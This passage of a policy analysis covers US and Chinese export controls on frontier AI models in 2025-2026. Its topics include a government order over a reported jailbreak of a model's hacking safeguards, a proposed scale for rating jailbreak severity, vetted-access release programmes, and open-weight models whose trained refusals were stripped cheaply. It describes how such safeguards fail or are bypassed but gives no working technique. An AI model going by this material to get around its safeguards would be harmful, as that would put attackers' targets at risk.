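The department had other routes, but none was much better. It could have put the models on its control list, but the only entry for model weights, 4E091, belonged to the Diffusion Rule that the administration had disowned. The Treasury has restricted cloud services for Russia through sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers more than exports. However, the act also protects trade in "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. A new statute would be the cleanest solution.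 Amodei had himself argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models if independent testing supported the decision and the law guarded against political favouritism.

### The lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which makes AI software for litigation, filed *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion asked a judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

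Legion argues that the order went beyond both the 2018 Act and the emergency-powers law, and that the models' answers are protected informational materials. It had few other arguments available, because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion therefore has to show that Lutnick had no power to issue the order or that he broke some other law. Showing that he reasoned badly or ignored evidence would not be enough.

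By early December 2026, no ruling or dismissal had become public. The government will presumably argue that the case has been moot since June 30, because there is no longer an order to cancel. Legion could reply that the department might issue a similar order and withdraw it before any court can rule. That argument gained some support in July, when Kessler told Congress that AI companies had now learned that BIS could restrict who gets their models.

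### What Anthropic promised

By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had fixed the reported problem, at least in a narrow sense, by training a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99 percent of cases. As a result, Fable now refuses more harmless programming requests, much as Moussouris had predicted when she wrote that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defenders. The benefit is hard to see, because when the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in the company's tests.

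The company also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and report them to the government, and it will share its new safeguards and its reports on attackers, the latter before publication.
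- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic had already been doing some of this for nearly two years, and its commitments carried no deadlines or penalties. They may matter most as a precedent. Trump's June 2 executive order made government testing of new models voluntary and, according to the R Street Institute, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. After the Fable order, a company that declines testing knows that it may receive a similar order. This gives the government much of the influence it would have under a licensing law, without the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that such a law would probably include.

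### Scoring the jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to give a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

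| Criterion | What raises the score | The jailbreak reported in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, since it exposed several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little effort or skill with AI models to turn the technique into an attack | Probably fairly high, since Moussouris found the technique easy |
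| Discoverability | Attackers can easily learn the technique | Low at first, then the maximum once the press had described it |

The June jailbreak therefore rates CJS-0, although it would score well above zero on at least two of the other criteria. The rating depends on the first criterion, which compares Fable with weaker models. If a government tester found even one flaw that only Fable could identify, that score would rise above zero, the other three would count, and the rating could be considerably higher.

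Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and knew how this case would score, so the result does not independently support its position. The rule about capability gain is still sensible, and export-control officials use the same reasoning when they ask about foreign availability. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have scored highly, but one that finds it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

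The draft also lets assessors raise a jailbreak's level when the calculation understates the danger, but they can never lower it. They may raise it if, for example, the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to fix. Moussouris had said that the Fable jailbreak could not meaningfully be fixed. She meant this as an argument for leaving Fable alone, but under the draft an official could have cited it as a reason to treat the jailbreak as more serious.

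A scale that measures each jailbreak against the other models on sale also misses dangers common to all of them. If five companies released equally capable models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one would score zero because an attacker could turn to the other four. No company would have a reason to act first, and the attacker would have five powerful hacking tools to choose from. Officials can use the scale to judge whether it is worth pulling one model off the market, but they would need another measure to see that the whole market had become more dangerous.

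## Release to approved users, 2025–2026

A company that doesn't trust its safeguards to stop everyone can offer a model without them only to users it has vetted. During 2026 this became the usual way to release models with the strongest hacking abilities. Approved users got a model with few restrictions, and everyone else got a version with safeguards, sometimes weeks later.

### Barring customers by their owners

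The crudest kind of vetting excludes a whole class of customer. Anthropic already refused to serve China, but Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route that September by barring any organisation controlled from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including any more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. Anthropic's stated reason is that those countries' laws can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, even if its managers object. A Singapore start-up with a Chinese majority owner therefore lost access even if its business was harmless. BIS adopted a similar ownership test for data-centre customers fourteen months later.

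An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's revenue was then a little over $5 billion a year, so $200 million would have been about 4 percent of it. OpenAI had already blocked access from China in 2024, although Semafor calls Anthropic's policy the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's policy was new in restricting customers based on who owned them.

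The restriction mostly removed customers who gave their real names. The distillation campaigns of 2026 still went ahead through fake accounts and resellers. But a large Chinese company now had to break Anthropic's terms to use Claude at all, which made it simpler to ban its accounts.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to fix flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable tool. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that "it will not be long before such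 capabilities proliferate".

Partners may use the model only for cybersecurity. Classifiers monitor for misuse but do not block anything, according to *Project Glasswing*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card. This is reasonable because defenders also write code that exploits flaws, and a filter that stopped attackers would stop them too. But it makes the choice of partners the main protection, since afterward Anthropic can only detect misuse and cut off access.

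By June 2 the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is about 200 each in eight weeks, though this is the number found, not the number fixed. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* notes that many were in fields the first group had neglected, such as power, water, telecoms and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

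The White House had opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organisations. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* attributes the opposition to national security concerns and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Adding organisations raises the security risk. If each had a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of its access to a thief or a dishonest employee, the chance of at least one such loss in a year would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent, with 50 organisations and about 87 percent with 200. But the provider can revoke stolen access once it notices the theft, and each water company left off the list has to defend itself with weaker tools.

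### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI had started its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* dates the scheme's main expansion to April 14, a week after Mythos Preview. The scheme was designed to admit far more people, and SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI was opening it to thousands of individual security professionals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for defensive work and less likely to refuse requests.

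| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Organisations that Anthropic invites | Individuals and organisations that apply |
| What the company checks | How important the organisation's software is, and how good its security is | Identity, intended use and track record |
| What members get | Mythos Preview | Fewer refusals, and GPT-5.4-Cyber in the top tiers |
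| Oversight | Classifiers that flag misuse without blocking it | Possible extra limits where OpenAI can't see what the user is doing |

Individuals prove their identity to OpenAI, and companies apply on behalf of whole teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* explains that members can reach higher tiers by giving more proof that they are legitimate defenders. Companies are asked about their intended use when they apply, and their answers become part of their contract with OpenAI, so a false answer is at least a breach of that contract.

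The extra limits apply to arrangements such as *zero data retention*, under which OpenAI does not keep a customer's conversations, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. This is a problem for a bank, which has good reason not to leave a list of its unrepaired flaws on another company's servers. OpenAI also has good reason for the limits, since it can't detect misuse in conversations it never sees.

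Checking someone's identity also reveals little about their intentions. One of the undergraduates in the Changsha hacking group had interned at a security company, experience that an honest applicant would also mention.

### The executive order of June 2

These arrangements were private until June, when President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), proposed a role for the government. The order told officials to build a classified set of tests for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross a threshold and become "covered frontier models". Since the tests cover only hacking, a model that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biological viruses would not qualify.

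Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model before the public does. If a developer used all 30 days and then gave partners a nine-week head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the public would get the model about three months after the government.

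Earlier versions of the order were stricter. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the previous version allowed 90 days. An early draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In the final text, the section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to release one.

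That clause is narrower than it appears because it restricts only its own section. It did not limit the Commerce Department's powers under the 2018 export-control law, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used those powers against Anthropic ten days later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. A developer can do little to contest the label. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, points to the classified record and the lack of a defined standard.

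### GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies on June 26.

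Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI said publicly only that it had shared the partners' names with the government. But Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said they sent officials a list and got feedback on it, but they could not explain how officials decided. If officials approved each name, the arrangement was close to licensing rather than the ordinary courtesy of sharing a list. Altman's account seems more candid because he was explaining the launch to his own staff.

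OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The restrictions ended in early July. Even then, a White House official denied giving a "green light", saying OpenAI didn't need one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) dates the general release to July 9. The thirteen-day delay probably did OpenAI little harm, and it gave officials time to test the model. It also set an example for the next company that officials ask to delay a release.

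### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House said it had finished its framework for testing AI models by the August 1 deadline. It went over the contents with companies on August 4 and decided not to publish them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

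Part of the White House's framework for regulating AI models leaked. The framework covers only closed models, and advisers told the companies that they would not test open-weight models for the time being, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. No single official was in charge of the framework. The article also cites a letter in which five Democratic senators asked what standards the White House was using and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic. In the article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, describes the result as a system of soft compliance. Ji thinks companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

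Officials have reasonable grounds for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and the tests may describe real weaknesses in government systems. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure. Publishing how long a review takes, who chooses the partners and how to appeal would not help hackers. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which models carry the label or whether officials have ever turned a partner down, so it is very hard to judge how well the framework has worked.

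The administration's other agreement is public, but it addresses unintended model behavior more than misuse by customers. On September 29 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to let independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended, and to prevent their tools from accidentally hacking into systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December the six signatories agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

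### Export controls as leverage

Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, responsible for its relations with AI companies. Asked in October whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep those companies in line, he said yes and cited the old limits on encryption. He added that Anthropic had been under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its jailbroken model, according to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

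Export law is meant to keep an item from a dangerous user, but Michael was describing a penalty for an uncooperative seller. A company can cooperate fully over a dangerous model, or refuse to withdraw a fairly safe one. This objection holds even if, as his defenders could say, a government needs some way to act fast and it is fairer to warn companies in advance. His remarks could help Legion LegalTech resist a claim that its lawsuit over the June order is moot.

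### Pausing, and powers to block

In late November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Having separate guarded and unguarded versions works only if the safeguards keep up with the underlying model, and Anthropic evidently thought they might not. The pause does not bind other companies, so customers who don't want to wait can go to a competitor.

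Anthropic also wants a law that would let the government block dangerous models, but it has proposed a high standard of proof. Its draft bill, circulated in Congress, would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. On Anthropic's account of the Fable jailbreak, the June order would easily have failed that test. An order against a truly dangerous model might also fail, because it is hard to prove that harm is imminent before anyone has used the model.

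By contrast, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The government would have to prove what a system can do or how it works, but not that a disaster was coming. Existing export law requires less of the government than either bill, at least at first, because officials can issue an is-informed letter without a judge's approval.

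Courts require less evidence for a short emergency order than for a permanent one. A blocking law could work the same way, allowing a brief suspension based on a credible test result but requiring much stronger evidence to keep the model off the market. The June order lasted 18 days, about as long as such a law might allow on limited evidence.

### Defenders first

Commey's model predicts a long wait for a substitute, and the best argument for approved access is that it lets at least some defenders skip that wait.

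How much approved users gain depends on what they can fix before others catch up. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after Mythos Preview. At the substitution rate Commey assumes for sophisticated adversaries, one of them would have had about a 15 percent chance of finding an equivalent in that time. Google can repair a self-updating browser in nine weeks, but a hospital whose scanner needs a technician's visit may need longer. Fixes can also make things worse for slow organisations, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was. To help such organisations, the June order on cybersecurity directed officials to set up a clearinghouse for patches and to get advanced models, where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

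Users without approval face false refusals. In a hypothetical case, one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99 percent of the malicious requests but wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 percent of the blocked requests would be harmless. Fable's fallback to a weaker Opus model does less harm than an outright refusal would. False refusals probably hurt independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software the most, because they do security work but may have no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals, which suits these users better than a list of invited organisations.

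### Who gets on the list

Being on the list is also a commercial advantage. JPMorganChase could check its systems with Mythos Preview while many rival banks could not. Amazon and Google, both launch partners, are investors in Anthropic. They also run much of the world's computing, so Anthropic could hardly have left them out, but an outsider can't easily tell whether their investment also played a part. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies made a similar complaint about the government's framework.

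Letting officials help choose the partners creates a risk of political as well as commercial favouritism. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could weaponise the selection. There is little evidence so far that they have. The White House restricted GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic, which was in court against the administration, received an order. Without published criteria, neither the companies nor the officials can show whether this treatment was fair.

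Allied governments have the least say. Britain's AI Security Institute received GPT-5.4-Cyber for testing, SecurityBrief UK reports, but every launch partner that Anthropic named for Glasswing was American. The June order then cut off foreign members, some for longer than American ones. GPT-5.6 also went to international partners only in a later round. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner under the framework. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply, according to Axios. A French electricity company may use the same software as an American one, with the same flaws. If it gets the tool two months later, attackers have two months to try attacks abroad that no longer work in the United States.

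Longer waits would give allies more reason to build or buy their own models, and competitors were already close. Other models had matched Fable on the flaws in Amazon's report, although that was much easier than the tasks that had made Mythos alarming. Once anyone can download an equally strong model for free, a list of approved users no longer restricts access to that capability.

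## Open-weight models and China's export restrictions, 2020–2026

By 2026 Chinese companies were publishing the strongest open-weight models, and anyone could download them, including the criminals and armed groups that American companies were trying to keep from using their models. The US government had little power over those releases, and the Chinese government had more. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on its companies' best models, though the proposal left the companies largely free to keep publishing open-weight models.

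### Why companies give weights away

Companies that give away expensive models usually have something else to sell. Meta earns its money from advertising. When it released the largest version of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that publishing models did not undercut Meta's revenue because it did not sell access to them. He also complained about Apple's rules for phone apps and did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If outside developers built their tools around Llama, it could become the industry standard, and Meta would get improvements it had not paid for.

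Alibaba rents out computing, and a company that adopts its free Qwen models needs somewhere to run them. Publishing models brings start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot attention, which helps them recruit engineers and sell hosted access. It also helps Chinese companies reach users such as a German bank that would never send customer data to a server in Hangzhou but may run a Chinese model on its own machines.

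The licence terms suggest what the companies want in return. Meta let almost anyone use Llama 2 commercially, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users, mostly Meta's direct competitors, had to ask permission. In its Kimi K2 licence, Moonshot asks companies to display the model's name on any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

The main drawback of publishing a model's weights is that other companies can host the model and compete with its developer on price. A company with the best model can charge well for access, so it has less reason to publish than a company in fifth place, which would give up little revenue. In 2025 Alibaba published the weights of most of its Qwen models but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, closed.

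Developers can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, whatever the licence terms. Pegasus stops working when NSO withholds updates, but a downloaded model keeps working as long as its owner has a computer that can run it. The developer can change its terms or take the file down, and law-abiding companies will probably comply, but a hacker with a copy can ignore both. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 researchers removed the trained refusals from Llama 2, including its largest version, for less than $200.

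The same permanence is valuable to honest users. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone, and researchers can examine the weights directly. Foreign customers also know that no government can switch the model off the way Washington did with Fable.

### The American debate to 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received more than 300 comments and reported in July 2024. It analyzed *marginal risk*, the harm that an open release makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. Marginal risk is similar to uplift, but its baseline includes closed models.

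The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence about new models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. That was reasonable for the models of 2024. But the plan depends on somebody spotting the danger before release, because a restriction imposed afterwards leaves every existing copy in place. A marginal risk that is small at release can also grow as users find better ways to adapt the model.

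Three months later, reports emerged that Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool, from Llama. They had used an early version with 13 billion parameters, or weights, and trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta said the use was unauthorised, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in AI. Within days, it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

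Meta's defence was self-serving but probably right about ChatBIT. A 13-billion-parameter model was small even then, and the researchers could have started from a Chinese one. China's civilian laboratories may have gained more from Llama. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI notes that many of them first built their own models on Llama and its architecture.

Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration restricted open weights at the time. The Biden administration exempted them from 4E091, its export control on model weights. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish more of them, partly because developers around the world might otherwise build on Chinese models.

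### Chinese models take the lead

Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16 percent for American models. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, reported that Chinese open models' share of its traffic rose from about 1 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 percent over the year. In August 2026, Yangcheng Evening News' *又一个领先！中国AI大模型下载量居全球榜首* (2026) relayed a claim from China's state broadcaster that Chinese models led the world in downloads. The broadcaster considered downloads the better sign of business adoption because banks, energy companies and government offices tend to install models on their own systems, while individuals pay for answers from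 hosted models.

Download counts are a rough measure of use because an automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while a bank may fetch it once and copy it to a thousand machines. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to try different models, so they aren't typical users. But the measures show the same trend, and Vagle's article on model weights, discussed below, describes open models as surging in popularity in the United States too.

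Around the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The best open models were still some months behind in December 2026. The gap varies by task. In Anthropic's June tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable, and its successor, Kimi K3, won a benchmark comparison in July.

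A seven-month lag changes the decision rule from the first section. Commey's model assumes that opportunistic users can hardly get a withheld model any other way, so in the invented example the full $5 billion of expected harm counted against the sale. A free download gives them another way. If the harm would be spread evenly over two years and an open model caught up after seven months, refusing the sale would prevent only 7/24 of the harm, or about $1.5 billion. That is less than the sale's $2 billion benefit, so the sale should now go ahead. This assumes that opportunists can run the open model and remove its safeguards, and that the developers who publish open models don't slow down.

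### What law can still reach

A developer needs no American licence to publish weights, because the export rules exclude published software. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Officials could intervene at several points, most effectively before publication, when the exclusion for published material does not yet apply and they can still send the developer an is-informed letter about a particular transfer. The exclusion already has an exception for some published encryption code, which stays under the rules unless its author notifies BIS and the National Security Agency of where it is. BIS could write a similar exception for the most capable weights, which would give officials warning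 of a release but little power to stop it.

The law also requires Americans to get a licence before supporting military intelligence users in China, even if the support involves nothing that is itself under export control. An American engineer could therefore break the law by adapting a free model for such a user without a licence.

Hardware is the other obvious target for controls. TMTPost reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least ten, and in practice probably two servers with eight each. The chips would cost $480,000 at the $30,000 each assumed earlier, or $48 an hour to rent at an assumed $3 per chip. Chip controls can therefore stop a country from serving such a model to a hundred million people, but they will hardly stop a gang from running one copy for a weekend.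 A cloud provider that checks its customers is better placed to stop the gang.

Websites that host models can remove them, but the hacking program ARTEX kept spreading after GitHub stopped hosting it. None of these measures lets the US government stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing a model it has already trained. The government's main means of control is restricting the chips used for training, and those restrictions take effect years before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

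### Are weights speech?

An American rule against publishing weights would also face a First Amendment challenge. The *Bernstein* ruling isn't binding, and it fits weights imperfectly. Cryptographers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads a model's billions of numbers that way, so weights look more like compiled code, and the ruling didn't decide whether compiled code is protected. The argument for protecting weights is that scientists publish them so that others can study them, and a growing field of research examines how models work internally.

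Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate them for what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. A court might treat a model that helps people build weapons the same way.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment covers model weights, but wants any system for licensing them to include First Amendment protections regardless. Those protections might resemble the Supreme Court's standard for film censorship boards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Under that standard, a censor must decide quickly, then go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule soon afterwards. Ordinary export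 licensing falls well short of this because its deadlines are loose and the courts have little role.

These protections would slow the government somewhat, and a judge would have to see evidence that officials may want to keep secret. But the system would be less likely to fail its first serious test, when officials might need it most. The opposite rule, barring Americans from downloading Chinese models, would raise a different problem. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that Americans have a right to receive foreign communist propaganda, and it struck down a law that made them ask the post office to deliver it.

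### TikTok and Manus

China restricts technology exports mainly through a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025), China's Ministry of Commerce announced a new revision of the catalogue, which it dated to 2001, and listed earlier revisions in 2008, 2020 and 2023. Companies may freely export technology that isn't on the list, though they have to register the contract.

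The 2020 revision came while buyers were negotiating for TikTok's American business, which President Trump had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell. On August 28 the ministry added "personalized push technology", which seemed to describe the algorithm that picks TikTok's videos, as IT Architects Alliance's *Will TikTok’s Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?* explains. The next day Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the state news agency that ByteDance should consider suspending the talks.

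No sale followed for more than five years. In January 2026 a group led by Oracle and other investors took control of the American business. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent and licensed the algorithm, which Beijing had listed, to the new company instead of selling it. The listing had given Beijing a say in the terms of the deal.

Manus was a harder case because the company had already moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. In March 2025, before the move, its Chinese founders launched an AI agent that could carry out tasks such as research and booking travel. Meta agreed in December to buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In spring 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, blocked the purchase.

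Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), an anonymous news digest and so a rather weak source, gives the agency's reasons. Manus had developed its core technology in China, handled large amounts of user data, and had not fully separated legally from two affiliated companies in Beijing. The agency cited its rules on foreign investment and on sending data abroad. It also cited the export catalogue, under which it treated Manus's core algorithms as restricted technology.

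The order to undo the sale of Manus was partly a warning to other founders. A start-up that develops its product in Beijing can no longer assume that moving its headquarters to Singapore will free it from Chinese law. Founders and investors lose an important way to cash out, which may reduce the money available for future Chinese start-ups. The technology was less distinctively Chinese than the decision implied. In 2025 one of the founders said that Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Qwen, so much of its intelligence was available to any competitor. Undoing the sale also could not remove the staff's knowledge of how to rebuild the product.

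### The October 2026 draft

Chinese officials had been discussing broader controls since June 2026, when the US government issued its order against Anthropic. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) describes closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Yang's *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (2026) reported in July that the plans would also cover foreign purchases of technology start-ups.

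On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) carries in full a long interview in which the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the draft.

The draft would restrict a large model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. Biden's officials used the same compute threshold for 4E091. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the spokesperson said that China had drawn on international practice.

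| Treatment under the draft | Examples |
|---|---|
| Export banned | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code; the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure |
| Licence required | Large models that meet one of the three tests; AI-assisted discovery of software flaws; design of some advanced AI chips |
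| Automatic licence | Publishing AI technology as open source; running a restricted model in the company's own cloud abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources |
| No licence | Hosted access through apps, websites or other companies' software; lightweight versions on users' own devices; technology that is already public |

The spokesperson said the deciding factor is whether restricted technology leaves China. The ministry says companies with an automatic licence can basically export as soon as they report. Information on the prohibited list comes partly from *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

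One part took effect immediately. Since October 16, exporters have had to register any transfer of a listed technology beforehand, and transfers already under way must be registered too. The duty covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and any change that puts its owner under foreign control, such as another sale like that of Manus. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, which will be easy where listing depends on parameter counts and harder where it depends on rankings.

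DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The registrations covered publishing models openly and licensing them for use abroad. Their completion within six days suggests that registration was not a serious obstacle for well-known companies, though state-affiliated media had good reason to publicise the easy cases.

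The public comment period closed on November 15. The registration duty lasts until the ministries issue a final list. They had apparently not issued one by early December, so the duty was still in force.

### Does Kimi K3 need a licence?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 passes the size test. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters. That article misattributes an Anthropic model to OpenAI, so its exact figure may be unreliable. But Chan Ho-Him (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, also puts K3 above 2 trillion, along with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max.

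It probably fails the computing test. A common estimate of training computation is

**C = 6 × N × D**

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Moonshot said that the earlier Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. If K3 uses the same proportion, N is about 90 billion. With 30 trillion tokens of text, an invented but plausible figure, C would be about 1.6 × 10^25, a sixth of the threshold. K3 would have needed about 185 trillion tokens to reach it. Later stages of training add more, but they would have to take five times as much computation as the first stage to close the gap.

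The size test therefore matters most for Chinese companies, which have saved on scarce chips by building models that use only a small part of their network at once. The test is also easy to avoid, because a company could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and lose very little quality.

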